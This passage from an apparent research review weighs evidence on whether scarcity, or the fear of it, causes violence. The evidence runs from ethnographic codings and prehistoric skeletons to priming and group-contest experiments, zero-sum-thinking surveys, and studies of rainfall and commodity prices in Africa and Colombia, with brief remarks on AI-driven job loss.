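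The victors' behavior fits other explanations just as well. A group with plenty of land might take more simply because it has won and can. The comparison between threatened societies and stricken ones is better evidence, because it separates expecting a loss from suffering one. How good it is depends on how the coders recognized a threat. Carol Ember's team later set out the scale for famine in a study of eastern Africa, and applied the same scale to natural disasters:

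| Score | What the ethnographer reported for the 25 years |
|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Enough food, or famine only in earlier times, or shortages that people covered with other foods |
| 2 (moderate) | No famine, but an "ever-present threat" of one |
| 3 (moderately high) | One famine |
| 4 (high) | More than one famine |

A score of 2 comes closest to anticipated privation, but it records the ethnographer's opinion, not the people's own expectations. An ethnographer might see danger in a dry landscape where the residents knew how to find food. A people who dreaded a repeat of their grandparents' famine would get a score of 1 if the ethnographer didn't mention the dread. Scores of 3 and 4 record actual losses, so the argument for fear depends on the societies with a score of 2. The Embers combined scores 2, 3 and 4 when they calculated their main results, so the correlation of 0.71 shows that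 societies exposed to disaster, whether or not it had struck, fought more often.

The Embers also cite a 1990 study of folktales by Cohen. It found that characters were more likely to attack others without provocation in tales from societies with unpredictable food shortages. Tales from these societies hardly mention natural disasters, which the Embers tentatively attribute to denial. But if the tales would count as a sign of fear whether or not they mentioned disasters, they add little support.

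### Injuries on skeletons

Archaeologists can study violence without relying on an ethnographer's opinion. *Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (Allen, Bettinger and colleagues, 2016) uses records of more than 3,900 burials from 127 sites, all from the last 1,500 years of the region's prehistory. It examines whether people fought because resources were scarce or because powerful leaders could force them to.

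They sorted the burials into the territories of 19 language groups. They measured scarcity by low plant growth, which they estimated from modern satellite data, assuming that the poorest territories today were also the poorest then. For political complexity, they used scores based on ethnographers' accounts. The scores distinguished, for example, a headman with an informal council of elders from one with assistants or a formal council.

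Sharp-force injuries, such as arrow wounds, were more common where plants grew less. Political complexity made no significant difference once the researchers took plant growth into account, but none of the 19 groups had a state, so this finding concerns fairly small differences in leadership. Blunt-force injuries to the head were not significantly related to plant growth or political complexity. About 94 percent of the sharp-force injuries definitely dated from around the time of death, compared with 24 percent of the blunt-force injuries, so the blows to the head may come from a different kind of fight, which people usually survived.

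Average plant growth measures a lasting condition, so the result seems to conflict with the Embers' finding that chronic shortage doesn't matter. Allen and colleagues suggest that the two findings could be reconciled if people on poor land run short more often and attack their neighbors when a shortage happens, or even when they expect one. But they also describe how poor land could cause violence without anyone going hungry. If people spread out until everyone could gather food equally fast, those on poor land would eat as well as anyone else but would need larger territories. They would know less about their neighbors and be less sure where the boundaries lay, so they would get into more disputes over trespassing. An arrowhead in a rib can't show which explanation is correct, whether the dead person was attacking or defending, or whether the killer came from another group.

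Young men usually do most of the fighting and dying in organized warfare, but in the Nasca highlands of Peru, archaeologists also found lethal injuries among women, children and the elderly. UC Santa Barbara's *A History of Violence* reports that women there were more often the victims, and that more than 13 percent of the population could expect to die violently. The researchers took this pattern as one of several signs of constant war between neighboring communities, but it doesn't show what they were fighting about.

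### Drought and crowding in the Andes

Skeletons and ice can preserve a record of many centuries, so researchers can compare dry and wet periods in the same region. Snyder and Haas (2023), in *Climate change intensified violence in the south-central Andean highlands*, compared injuries on 2,753 skulls with the yearly layers of ice on the Quelccaya glacier, which are thinner in dry years. In the highlands, the odds that a skull had an injury rose by a factor of 2.4 for every 10-centimeter decrease in yearly ice. For example, if 20 percent of skulls from one period had injuries, about 37 percent would have them in a period with 10 centimeters less ice per year.

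Snyder and Haas found no such relationship on the coast or at middle elevations. They suggest that coastal people could rely on rich fisheries, while groundwater and trade may have protected farmers at middle elevations. They also found no link between violence and how much the ice varied from year to year. This counts against the idea that unpredictability is what matters, but the test is crude because many of the burials are dated only to a broad range, so the measure may cover several generations with very different weather.

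A good climate could also lead to scarcity and violence, because more people had to share the land. McCool, Codding and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change–induced population pressure drives high rates of lethal violence*, studied 149 skulls from the Nasca highlands, each radiocarbon-dated to between 750 and 1450. Lethal injuries were more common when rainfall was higher, apparently because more people then lived in a few narrow valleys with little farmland. Once the researchers accounted for population, rainfall had no significant effect of its own. McCool told the University of Utah that people had moved in from neighboring regions where there was drought.

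The explanation is incomplete, because violence first rose while the population was still small, during a relatively dry interval, and remained high after the population had begun to fall. McCool and colleagues suggest that early settlers claimed the best land and pushed later arrivals onto worse plots, and that mistrust may have kept the fighting going later. The population estimate is also a problem because it assumes that more dated remains mean more living people. The same 149 skulls supplied both the dates and the injuries, so a massacre would add to both and could look like a population boom.

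McCool, Wilson and colleagues' larger study, *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* (2025), covered 7,983 adults from across the central Andes over 10,000 years. About 21 percent had injuries to the head or face. The researchers concluded that a stable climate promoted peace more than an abundant one. These injuries were less common in drier conditions, which were also more stable, and in centuries with fewer El Niño events, which bring floods to the coast.

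This would fit the Embers' emphasis on unpredictable disasters, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Average rainfall and variation in rainfall were so closely correlated that the researchers left the variation out of their models, so the results cannot show which of the two mattered. The measures of variation in rain and temperature also described differences between places within 20 kilometers of a site, not between years. El Niño frequency is closer to what a farmer would have feared, but it changed the predicted chance of no injury by only three to five percentage points.

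### Fighting in times of plenty

Other evidence suggests that some people fight more when food is abundant, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* (McCool, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) compared 53 populations and found that violence among farmers was highest in poor environments, while violence among foragers was highest in rich ones. The researchers argue that mobile foragers cannot store much wealth, so they fight for status, mates and allies, and have more energy to do so when food is plentiful. Farmers, by contrast, can seize land and stored food. The Californians studied by Allen and colleagues were hunter-gatherers, but they stored food and treated it as private property, which may explain why they resembled farmers.

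The contrast between farmers and foragers partly overlaps with a difference in how violence was measured. Evidence on farmers came from skeletons with any violent injury, while evidence on foragers came mainly from ethnographers' counts of violent deaths. The researchers believe this should not affect the direction of the patterns, but using skeletons for both groups would make the comparison more convincing. They also doubt that starvation is a common motive for war. If it were, they argue, women and older people should take part much more often, but most fighters are young men. This is not strong evidence against fear of scarcity, since a hungry community might still send its young men to fight for everyone.

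Researchers have long disagreed about whether scarcity drives livestock raids among herders in northern Kenya, which are often deadly. Witsenburg and Adano (2009), in *Of Rain and Raids*, found that raids in Marsabit District killed more people in wet seasons, when water and pasture were plentiful and the animals were healthy. This looks like the rapacity effect, since healthy animals are worth more and can probably be driven farther. In 2012, however, Carol Ember and three colleagues found that violence in neighboring Turkana District was more intense in dry months and drought years.

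To resolve the disagreement, Ember, Skoggard and colleagues (2014), in *Rain and Raids Revisited*, looked separately at six ethnic groups in and around Marsabit from 1998 to 2009. For most of the groups, though not all, intense violence was more common in drier times. Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. Jensen, Lopez-Rivas and colleagues, in *Weathering conflict*, found that poor pasture increased conflict in dry seasons, while good pasture increased it in the rainy seasons that followed. Need and opportunity may both cause raids, at different times of year. According to *Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change and Conflict in Africa* (2024), low rainfall in a neighboring group's territory leads to more conflict only if that group moves its herds with the seasons.

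Raids can also cause scarcity. Hendrickson, Mearns and Armon (2020), in *Livestock Raiding Among the Pastoral Turkana of Kenya*, argue that people wrongly blame famine among the Turkana on drought alone, when raiding does much to destroy the ways herders cope with drought. If the same happened elsewhere, some societies in the Embers' sample may have faced famine because they were often at war. The Embers' measure of natural disasters is less open to this objection, because raids don't cause droughts.

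### Societies with a state

The link between disasters and war was weaker when the Embers included states in their sample. Ember and two colleagues later compared about 40 cultures in eastern Africa and found a sharper contrast between states and other societies. In societies without a state, unpredictable food problems again went with more frequent war, but it was less clear whether resource problems led fighters to take more land, goods and captives, or to commit more atrocities. In states, almost all of these relationships tended to run in the opposite direction.

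The Embers had suggested two reasons why natural disasters might matter less to states. A government can send surplus food to a stricken area, and it may go to war over resources other than food. Both would explain a weaker relationship, but not a reversed one. Disasters may make war harder for a state, because a ruler whose subjects have lost their crops collects less tax to pay soldiers. The reversal could also be due to chance, since the sample included only a few states and one or two unusual cases could have changed the result. For the other societies, the team had left out close neighbors to test whether they distorted the findings, but there were too few states to repeat that test.

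A modern state differs even more from the villages in the Embers' sample. A villager who feared a drought could help seize a neighbor's field and plant it, but an office worker who fears unemployment cannot take over someone else's salary, and usually has savings, benefits or a vote to fall back on. The correlation of 0.71 therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk of war in an industrial country. Evidence from herders is more relevant to places where the state has little control. *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed* applies a similar theory to a rich country, but most homicides are not collective conflict.

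The distinction between threatened and familiar losses may still be useful. Droughts return at irregular intervals, so people who depend on rain may never stop fearing them. A trade that machines take over is more likely to disappear for good. If workers reacted as the Embers think villagers did, the danger of conflict would be greatest while they did not know whose jobs would go. The danger would fade once low pay had become normal, as relative deprivation theory also predicts. The Embers proposed that countries agree in advance to help each other after disasters, so that people would have less to fear. They found a weaker link between disasters and war when they included states, many of which could move food to where people needed it. That finding is at least consistent with the idea behind their proposal.

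## Experiments and surveys on scarcity, outsiders and zero-sum thinking

Psychologists can study the fear of scarcity more directly than archaeologists, who can't tell from an injured skull what the attacker was afraid of. They can give randomly chosen participants a sense of scarcity, then compare how those participants and the others treat outsiders. But nobody in these experiments loses a livelihood, and the worst that participants can do to each other is usually to withhold or take a little money.

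### Scarcity and the perception of race

In *Economic scarcity alters the perception of race*, Krosch and Amodio (2014) tested whether scarcity affects how people see faces. In one experiment, 63 people, none of them Black, looked at faces that blended Black and White features in different proportions and classified each face as Black or White. Before each face, a word flashed on the screen for 20 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. One group got words about scarcity, such as "scarce" and "limited". A second group got neutral words such as "fluffy", and a third got unpleasant words such as "brutal". According to Medical Xpress' *As economy declines, African-Americans appear 'blacker,' study shows* (2014), the scarcity group called a face Black once it was 35 percent Black, compared with 41 percent for the neutral group and 43 percent for the unpleasant-word group. The Journalist's Resource's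 *How economic scarcity can alter perceptions of race* gives 40 percent for the scarcity group, which may be a mistake, since it is close to the average of all three groups.

In the first of two further experiments, 62 people each had $10 to share with a partner. Some learned that $10 was the most anyone could have received, and others (the scarcity group) that they had received $10 out of a possible $100. While they waited, they looked at 400 pairs of faces and picked the one in each pair that looked Black. The researchers merged each group's choices into a composite face, and a new set of people judged the scarcity group's composite to be darker and more stereotypically Black. In the second experiment, 59 White adults in a city park said how they would divide $15 between the people in the two composites, and they gave less to the one from the scarcity group.

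The park study did not make participants feel scarcity, and all of them judged the same two pictures. It shows that they gave less to one darker face than to one lighter face, but not that people who fear scarcity give less to Black people. *Race and recession* (Krosch, Tyler and Amodio, 2017) tested that more directly by having participants divide money between Black and White recipients. When the money seemed scarce, participants with little personal motivation to avoid prejudice gave Black recipients less than White ones, while those with a strong motivation gave Black recipients more. An average over all participants could have hidden these opposite reactions.

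The same experiments cast doubt on Krosch and Amodio's earlier suggestion that scarcity might increase discrimination by using up the mental effort people need to keep their prejudices in check. If so, discrimination should be greatest when people decide in a hurry, but Krosch, Tyler and Amodio found that it was greatest when people had the chance to deliberate.

Another possibility is that words about scarcity remind people of a stereotype that Black people are poor. Pilucik and Madsen (2017) pointed out in *The Effect of Economic Scarcity Priming on Perception of Race* that the two explanations predict different results for Black participants. If scarcity makes people guard the boundaries of their own group, Black participants should classify more of the mixed faces as White. If it calls up a stereotype, they should classify more of the faces as Black, as White participants do. After seeing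 pictures of recession and poverty, Black participants raised the share of faces they called Black from 49 to 58 percent. The share rose from 53 to 57 percent among White participants and from 52 to 57 percent among Asian participants, who had no group of their own to guard in this task.

These results favor the stereotype explanation, as does a conference poster by Berkebile, Krosch and Amodio (2017), *Perceived Scarcity Increases Stereotyping of Black Americans As Poor and Hostile*. But everyone in Pilucik and Madsen's first experiment saw neutral pictures of clocks before the first set of faces and the pictures of poverty before the second. The results would look the same if people tend to call more faces Black as they go on.

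Antunes, Gonçalves and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Economic Scarcity on Race Perception*, looked for the effect among people in real hardship. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they gave a similar task to 271 Brazilians, about half of them from families that had received emergency government aid. The two groups began to call a face Black at almost exactly the same point. They differed by 0.04 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals typically vary), and 0.2 would usually count as small. Unemployment in the family made no difference either, nor did agreement with statements such as that White people lose when Black people gain. In Krosch and Amodio's first experiment, however, 70 people's answers to such statements had correlated with how they saw the faces.

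The Brazilian study's evidence against the effect has limits. Its sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.1. Brazilians may also classify people by race differently from Americans, and some families on emergency aid had been poor long before the pandemic, so the comparison partly reflected chronic poverty. Still, an effect that appears after people see a word for 20 milliseconds but not after months of lost income probably explains little about real recessions.

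### Why brief cues are a weak test

Psychologists call a cue such as the flashed word "sparse" a prime. It doesn't tell people that they are about to become poorer, how much they will lose or whose fault it is. Its influence may last only seconds, while a person who fears for a job may worry for months. Real fear might work differently from a prime, and could be dangerous even if primes have no effect. Some researchers studying AI and jobs have used forecasts about people's own occupations, which come closer to what people face when they expect hardship.

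Findings based on primes have also had a mixed record when other researchers repeated them. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies of the psychology of scarcity and reported "some strong successes and other undeniable failures". One success, listed in FORRT's *Effects of Perceived Scarcity on Financial Decision Making*, concerned how much people borrow. The result was less clear for the study most relevant to conflict, which had reported that reminders of scarcity could make people either selfish or generous. FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity* records that in the repeat, with about 400 people, the reminder made no overall difference to generosity, which depended instead on how much participants generally cared about others' welfare. Another earlier experiment had reported that pictures of a recession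 made people from poorer childhoods more impatient for money, but *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* did not find this effect.

Researchers can easily mistake the effect of an experiment's rules for a state of mind, as a well-known shooting game shows. Players fired blueberries at targets. "Poor" players had three shots per level, and "rich" players had 15. The poor scored more points per shot, and the researchers who ran the game concluded that scarcity makes people concentrate. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) reanalyzed the data and found no significant difference between the groups on the first three shots of each level. A later, larger run of the game confirmed that there was no meaningful difference. The rich had a lower average because they kept firing after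 they had hit most of the targets.

### Attack in contests between groups

Games in which one group can take another's money resemble conflict more closely than judgments about faces do. De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann (2022), in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, ran such games with 462 people, whose average age was about 22. Three attackers faced three defenders for 30 or 40 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 units of money and could put any amount of it into their own group's pool. Money put into either pool was lost. If the attackers' pool was larger than the defenders', the attackers divided everything the defenders had kept. Otherwise, everyone kept what they had not spent. The instructions used the names Group A and Group B and did not mention attack or defense.

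In some rounds, players faced a 40 percent risk of losing whatever money they had kept, much as a farmer might lose a crop. The risk did not apply to money that attackers took from defenders. The table shows the results of the first experiment when the attackers' own money was safe and when it was at risk, alongside De Dreu and colleagues' calculations for purely selfish players who were indifferent to risk.

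| | Attackers' money safe | Attackers' money at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average spent on attack, out of 20 (calculated) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Average spent on attack, out of 20 (actual) | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Attacks that succeeded (calculated) | 37.5% | 53% |
| Attacks that succeeded (actual) | 39% | 76% |

Risk raised spending on attack by about 40 percent and nearly doubled the share of attacks that succeeded. A risk to the defenders' own money had little effect on their spending on defense. Spending on attack was already higher in the first round, before anyone had lost anything. This is evidence for the claim about fear, because the players were responding to a loss they expected. They also reported more stress when their money was at risk, and in answers about imagined situations they found it easier to justify exploiting another group.

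But the rules of the game could account for most of this. A player who spends one unit on attack gives up the full unit when money is safe, but only 0.6 on average when there is a 40 percent chance of losing it anyway. The prize keeps its full value. The theory of opportunity cost predicts more fighting in this situation, even without fear or hostility. The calculated spending of selfish players rises by 4.9 units, more than the actual rise of 3.2. De Dreu and colleagues report that attackers' spending above the calculated level grew from 2.4 to 3.8 units, and take this as a sign of psychological forces such as solidarity. By the averages in the table, however, the excess shrank from 2.4 to less than 1.

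The success rate is better evidence that something else was going on, since 76 percent is well above the calculated 53 percent, though the difference was only just statistically significant. A second experiment also hints at this. In some attacking groups, all three members faced a 40 percent risk, while in others the members faced risks of 20, 40 and 60 percent. The members with a 20 percent risk had the most to lose by spending, but they spent more on attack than members of the groups where everyone faced 40 percent. They seem to have been supporting teammates who were worse off.

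Players who wanted to help their group also had to attack, because they could not store food, trade with the other group or buy insurance together. People seldom attack outsiders when they have other choices. *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* notes that bias between groups in economic games comes mainly from cooperation within each group, and that aggression toward the other group is rare. The contests show that people will take from strangers when taking is profitable and nothing else would help, but they can't show how often frightened people would attack if they had alternatives.

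### Cooperation under shared hardship

Hardship can also make people more willing to help each other. In the contests, attackers whose money was at risk were less likely to contribute nothing and let others pay, and members of the same group contributed more equal amounts. De Dreu and colleagues cite earlier research, including a study of natural disasters, in which people facing a shared threat formed closer groups and gave more to the common good.

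Cooperation within a group probably made attacks more effective in the contests, so it isn't necessarily peaceful. Whether people cooperate or compete may depend on whom they regard as part of their group. Neighbors of different backgrounds may fill sandbags together when a flood threatens their town, but compete with each other when jobs are scarce. The participants in *Race and recession* who gave Black recipients more when money was scarce show that even competition for a limited sum doesn't always make people favor their own group.

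Whether people can do anything useful together probably also matters. De Dreu and colleagues mention some evidence that groups innovate more in harsh and unpredictable conditions, but it is still unclear whether the chance to innovate would make them less likely to attack. An experiment could test this by letting players choose between an attack and a shared investment that reduces everyone's risk.

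### Zero-sum thinking

Zero-sum thinking is the belief that one person's or group's gain means a loss for another. It could link fear of scarcity to hostility, because people who hold this belief tend to see others' success as a cause of their own losses. The most detailed evidence on who thinks this way comes from *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of about 20,400 US residents conducted between 2020 and 2023.

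The survey asked how strongly people agreed with four statements:

- When one ethnic group in the country gets richer, the other groups usually pay for it.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, this generally comes at the expense of citizens.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others.

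People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.57), even though the statements appeal to different political camps. Chinoy and colleagues therefore combined the answers into a single index from 0 to 1. Younger people, Black respondents and those with household incomes under $25,000 scored higher on average.

People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor, affirmative action for women and Black Americans, and tighter limits on immigration. Democrats usually favor the first two policies and Republicans the third, but the same reasoning can lead to all three. Someone who thinks the rich gained their wealth at the expense of the poor has a reason to tax the rich, and someone who thinks immigrants gain at the expense of citizens has a reason to keep immigrants out.

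The outlook therefore helps explain disagreements within each party. Democrats scored slightly higher than Republicans on average, but the two parties' scores overlapped almost completely. Republicans with high scores favored redistribution more than other Republicans did, and Democrats with high scores were more opposed to immigration than other Democrats. Democrats in the top quarter of the index were also unusually likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern well, since the link between high scores and support for redistribution was stronger among people with high incomes, who would presumably pay for the redistribution.

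The link with immigration is partly built into the index, because saying that noncitizens gain at citizens' expense already expresses a view about immigrants. Among people without recent immigrants in their family, those with the highest possible index score were about 0.17 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of opposition to immigration than those with the lowest. When Chinoy and colleagues left the statement about citizenship out of the index, the difference fell to about 0.07. The smaller difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it leaves most of the variation in views on immigration unexplained.

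Chinoy and colleagues also asked about respondents' parents and grandparents, and found that family history went with zero-sum thinking in three ways:

- **Mobility.** People whose families had risen in relative income over the generations had lower scores.
- **Immigration.** Immigrants averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 for people with no immigrants among their parents or grandparents. People whose grandparents grew up in counties that received many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 also had lower scores.
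- **Enslavement.** Black respondents averaged 0.58 and White respondents 0.50. Scores were higher among people who reported an enslaved ancestor, and among people who grew up in counties where more of the population had been enslaved in 1860.

Each of these experiences might teach a family something about how people become rich. A slaveholder's gain was the enslaved person's loss, so descendants who see the world in zero-sum terms may be drawing on accurate knowledge of the past. The measure of enslavement is rough, because respondents decided for themselves what counted, and some included the Holocaust or indentured servitude. White respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.14 higher than other White respondents, while the difference among Black respondents was only 0.02. Chinoy and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller among Black respondents because racism affected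 all Black Americans, whether or not their own ancestors had been enslaved. But people with a zero-sum outlook might also be more willing to describe an ancestor's hardship as enslavement.

Upward mobility was associated with less zero-sum thinking, but downward mobility was not associated with more. This fits poorly with the claim that loss makes people hostile. Relative deprivation theory would predict the strongest reaction among people who had fallen below their parents. Chinoy and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. If it holds up, lack of progress may matter more than decline, and families whose position had not changed for two generations would be as inclined to zero-sum thinking as families that had become poorer.

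In data from 72 countries, people who grew up while their country's economy was growing quickly were also less likely to say that people can only get rich at the expense of others. But an extra three percentage points of annual growth over the first 20 years of life went with a zero-sum score only about 0.01 lower on a 0-to-1 scale. A recession of a year or two would presumably change adults' outlook even less, unless recent events matter more than childhood, a question Chinoy and colleagues leave for future research.

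The study is largely correlational, so people's politics might shape their outlook rather than the reverse, or both might come from something the survey did not measure. Controls for beliefs such as trust and the importance of luck make some of these alternatives less likely. The survey measured views on policy and a few peaceful actions, such as donating money or signing a petition, but not violence.

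### How far along the chain the evidence goes

The experiments and surveys mostly concern the early steps from fear to violence. The contests give the best evidence that expecting a loss makes people feel threatened, because players reported more stress when their money was at risk. There is weaker evidence that feeling a loss then leads people to blame another group. People who think in zero-sum terms are more likely to want to restrict immigration, but nobody in Chinoy and colleagues' survey was told to expect a loss, and the experiments on faces may have measured a stereotype about poverty.

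The only evidence the contests offer on the link between blame and organization is that people who already belong to a group work together more closely under risk. De Dreu and colleagues put the players into groups and gave each group a common fund, whereas displaced workers would start without a group or a fund.

None of these studies observed violence. The closest is *COVID-19—Related Assault on Asians*, a survey in the United States and India. People under more economic hardship were less supportive of compensating assault victims and punishing the attackers. This may have little to do with hostility toward Asians, because in the experiments in *When resources run short*, scarcity made people spend less on punishing wrongdoers in general. Less concern for victims could make violence easier for those already inclined to it, but we can't tell from the survey whether hardship made anyone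 more likely to commit an assault.

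## Natural experiments with weather and prices

Civil wars often coincide with poor years, but war also makes countries poor, and the damage can begin before the fighting does because farmers who expect a war may not plant. To test whether poverty leads people to fight, economists therefore rely on natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's income. Changes in rainfall are one such event in places where most people live off unirrigated crops. Changes in world prices are another, because a coffee grower in Colombia earns less when Vietnam exports more, whatever is happening in Colombia. Unlike laboratory games, studies of these events can measure real attacks and deaths.

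### Rain and civil war in Africa

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) covers 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 1999. It counts a country as having a civil conflict in any year when fighting between its government and an armed group killed at least 25 people. This was true of 27 percent of the country-years in the data.

The method first estimates how much rain affects the economy. When rainfall dropped by 20 percent from one year to the next, an ordinary change in the region, economic growth was about 1 percentage point lower. It then estimates how much rain affects conflict. After the same drop in rainfall, the chance of conflict in the following year was about 2.4 percentage points higher. If rain affects conflict only through the economy, each lost point of growth added about 2.4 points to the risk. The full calculation, which allows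 for rainfall in two years, gives about 2.5 points. A five-point fall in growth would then raise the risk by more than 12 points, or nearly half of its usual level.

This famous figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that allows for an increase of anywhere from 2 to 24 points. Rain also had only a weak influence on growth, which makes the method less reliable. Rain alone rarely reduced a country's growth by as much as five points, so the figure depends on assuming that the effect on conflict grows in proportion to the loss. When Miguel and colleagues compared growth and conflict directly, without using rain, they found no significant relationship. They suspect that errors in African income statistics hid one.

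The estimated effect was about as large in richer and more democratic African countries as in poorer and less democratic ones. The study cannot show why lost income led to conflict. Unemployed young men may have been easier to recruit, or poor governments may have been less able to stop a rebellion. Miguel and colleagues think both happened. They could not test whether hunger or resentment of the rich also contributed, because most of the region lacked reliable figures on hunger and inequality.

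### A dispute over how to measure a drought

Miguel and colleagues defined a rainfall shock as a change from the previous year. Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected that this measure can be misleading because rainfall usually returns to normal after an unusual year. Suppose a country that normally gets 1,000 millimeters of rain a year gets 1,300 one year and 1,000 the next. Rainfall drops by 23 percent in the second year, even though there is no drought.

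Ciccone repeated the analysis using the amount of rain in each year instead of the change. Conflicts were more likely to break out two years after a wet year, but not significantly more likely after a dry one. In newer data running to 2009, Ciccone found no robust link between rain and conflict by either measure. A follow-up article, *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, argues that a method unsuited to temporary losses can make them appear to increase the risk of conflict when they actually reduce it.

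Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the link between growth and conflict remained when they used rainfall to predict growth, though it was slightly weaker and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They added that rainfall had stopped predicting African growth after 1999, perhaps because other parts of the economy had grown faster than farming. If so, the newer data show that dry years no longer led to conflict, but show little about the effect of losing income.

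They defended using changes by arguing that people react strongly to having less than they are used to. This argument fits poorly with the theory that people fight when the opportunity cost is low. A farmer whose harvest has returned to normal after a very good year can earn as much as usual by farming, so he has no more reason than usual to join a rebel army for the pay. If such farmers do rebel, disappointment is a better explanation, as relative deprivation theory would predict.

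Miguel and Satyanath also said they had not yet found a local study that linked better rainfall to more conflict. Witsenburg and Adano had published such a study two years earlier, on livestock raids in Kenya, although those raids were not civil war. The two sides agreed that local data would be more informative than national averages. The list of conflicts had also changed. The version available in 2011 had a correlation of 0.85 with the one used in 2004.

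### Coffee and oil in Colombia

The data from Colombia are much better. Its civil war began in the 1960s, and by the 1990s left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were all fighting one another, though the army often sided with the paramilitaries. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) uses a record of more than 21,000 violent events in over 950 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. The record draws on newspapers and reports from Catholic priests working in remote places that journalists seldom covered.

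They chose coffee and oil because the two products affect local people very differently. Workers pick Colombian coffee by hand, and in 1997 the crop provided about 30 percent of rural jobs. Oil production employs few people but generates royalties for the local government. A fall in coffee prices should therefore mainly reduce wages, while a rise in oil prices should mainly increase the money that armed groups can steal.

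Between 1997 and 2003, the price Colombian growers received for coffee fell by about half, largely because Brazil and Vietnam were exporting more. Colombia exported enough coffee for its own war to affect the world price, so Dube and Vargas used only the price movements they could trace to exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. Oil did not pose this problem, because Colombia supplied less than 1 percent of world exports. The oil price roughly quadrupled in real pesos between 1998 and 2005.

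Dube and Vargas compared the change in violence in places that produced coffee with the change in places that did not. Violence was rising in much of Colombia during these years, so looking only at coffee towns before and after the price fell would overstate the effect of the price. If attacks rose from five to nine in a coffee town, for example, and from four to six in a town without coffee, the fall in price would account for two of the coffee town's four extra attacks.

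| Outcome, compared with other municipalities | Coffee price falls | Oil price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla attacks | Up 18% | No clear change |
| Paramilitary attacks | Up 31% | Up 14% |
| Clashes between armed groups | Up 22% | No clear change |
| War deaths | Up 14% | No clear change |
| Wages and hours worked | Down | No clear change |
| Local government revenue | No clear change | Up |
| Paramilitary kidnappings of politicians and community leaders | No clear change | Up |

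The percentages average the effect of each price change over the seven years of the coffee slump or the eight years of the oil boom. The gap was wider at the worst point of the slump. The same estimates imply that in 2003 a typical coffee municipality had about 0.6 more guerrilla attacks a year than it would have had at 1997 prices. The average across all municipalities at the time was about 0.5. Dube and Vargas calculate that the slump led to about 1,000 additional deaths.

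Violence increased both when coffee became cheaper and when oil became more expensive, and neither poverty nor loot alone explains both results. The bottom half of the table helps explain them. When coffee became cheaper, people earned less by working, but armed groups could still take about as much as before, which is the opportunity cost effect. Paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the legal minimum wage, and the largest guerrilla group at least provided food and clothing. When oil became more expensive, wages stayed about the same, but there was more to take, which is the rapacity effect. Paramilitaries drilled so many holes in the country's main pipeline that people called it "the flute". In one municipality, they made officials award public contracts to particular firms and took 30 percent of the money.

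Dube and Vargas also tested other explanations. One was that coffee growers had switched to coca, the raw material for cocaine, and attracted drug gangs, but satellite images showed that coca had spread no more in coffee areas than elsewhere. Another was that officials in oil towns had hired paramilitaries as guards. Violence should then have increased most where politicians sympathetic to paramilitaries controlled the local council, but it did not. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil.

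Some of the evidence for this contrast is thin. Only 39 municipalities produced oil, and the fall in wages was only marginally significant, though the fall in hours was clearer. More importantly, the war was already decades old when coffee prices fell. The slump gave existing armies more recruits, but it isn't evidence that people who lose their income will form an army where there isn't one.

Oil is the closer parallel to an economy in which AI increases output but not wages. However, AI profits would be harder to seize than oil money, which armed groups could get by tapping pipelines or threatening mayors.

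### Do price shocks start wars?

In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) used export prices for most of the developing world to study the outbreak of war directly. They found that price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the shocks were large and the countries were at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly. Bazzi and Blattman concluded that wars start and continue for different reasons. This fits the Colombian results, which concern a war already under way.

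Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion about farm prices, mainly because he disagreed about how to combine the prices of a country's exports into one index. Bazzi and Blattman gave each product a weight that changed over time with its share of exports. Ciccone argues that such an index can move even when no price has changed. Suppose a country exports equal amounts of two crops, with log prices of 1 and 2, so its index is 1.5. If unrest drives farmers out of the region that grows the cheaper crop, and that crop's share falls to 30 percent, the index rises to 1.7 and the data show a price boom during the unrest.

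When Ciccone kept the weights fixed, higher farm prices clearly made civil war less likely to begin. The data cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. A typical rise in prices (one standard deviation) reduced the risk of a new war by about 30 percent, which would lower a 2 percent annual risk to 1.4 percent. With Bazzi and Blattman's changing weights, the estimated effect was usually less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

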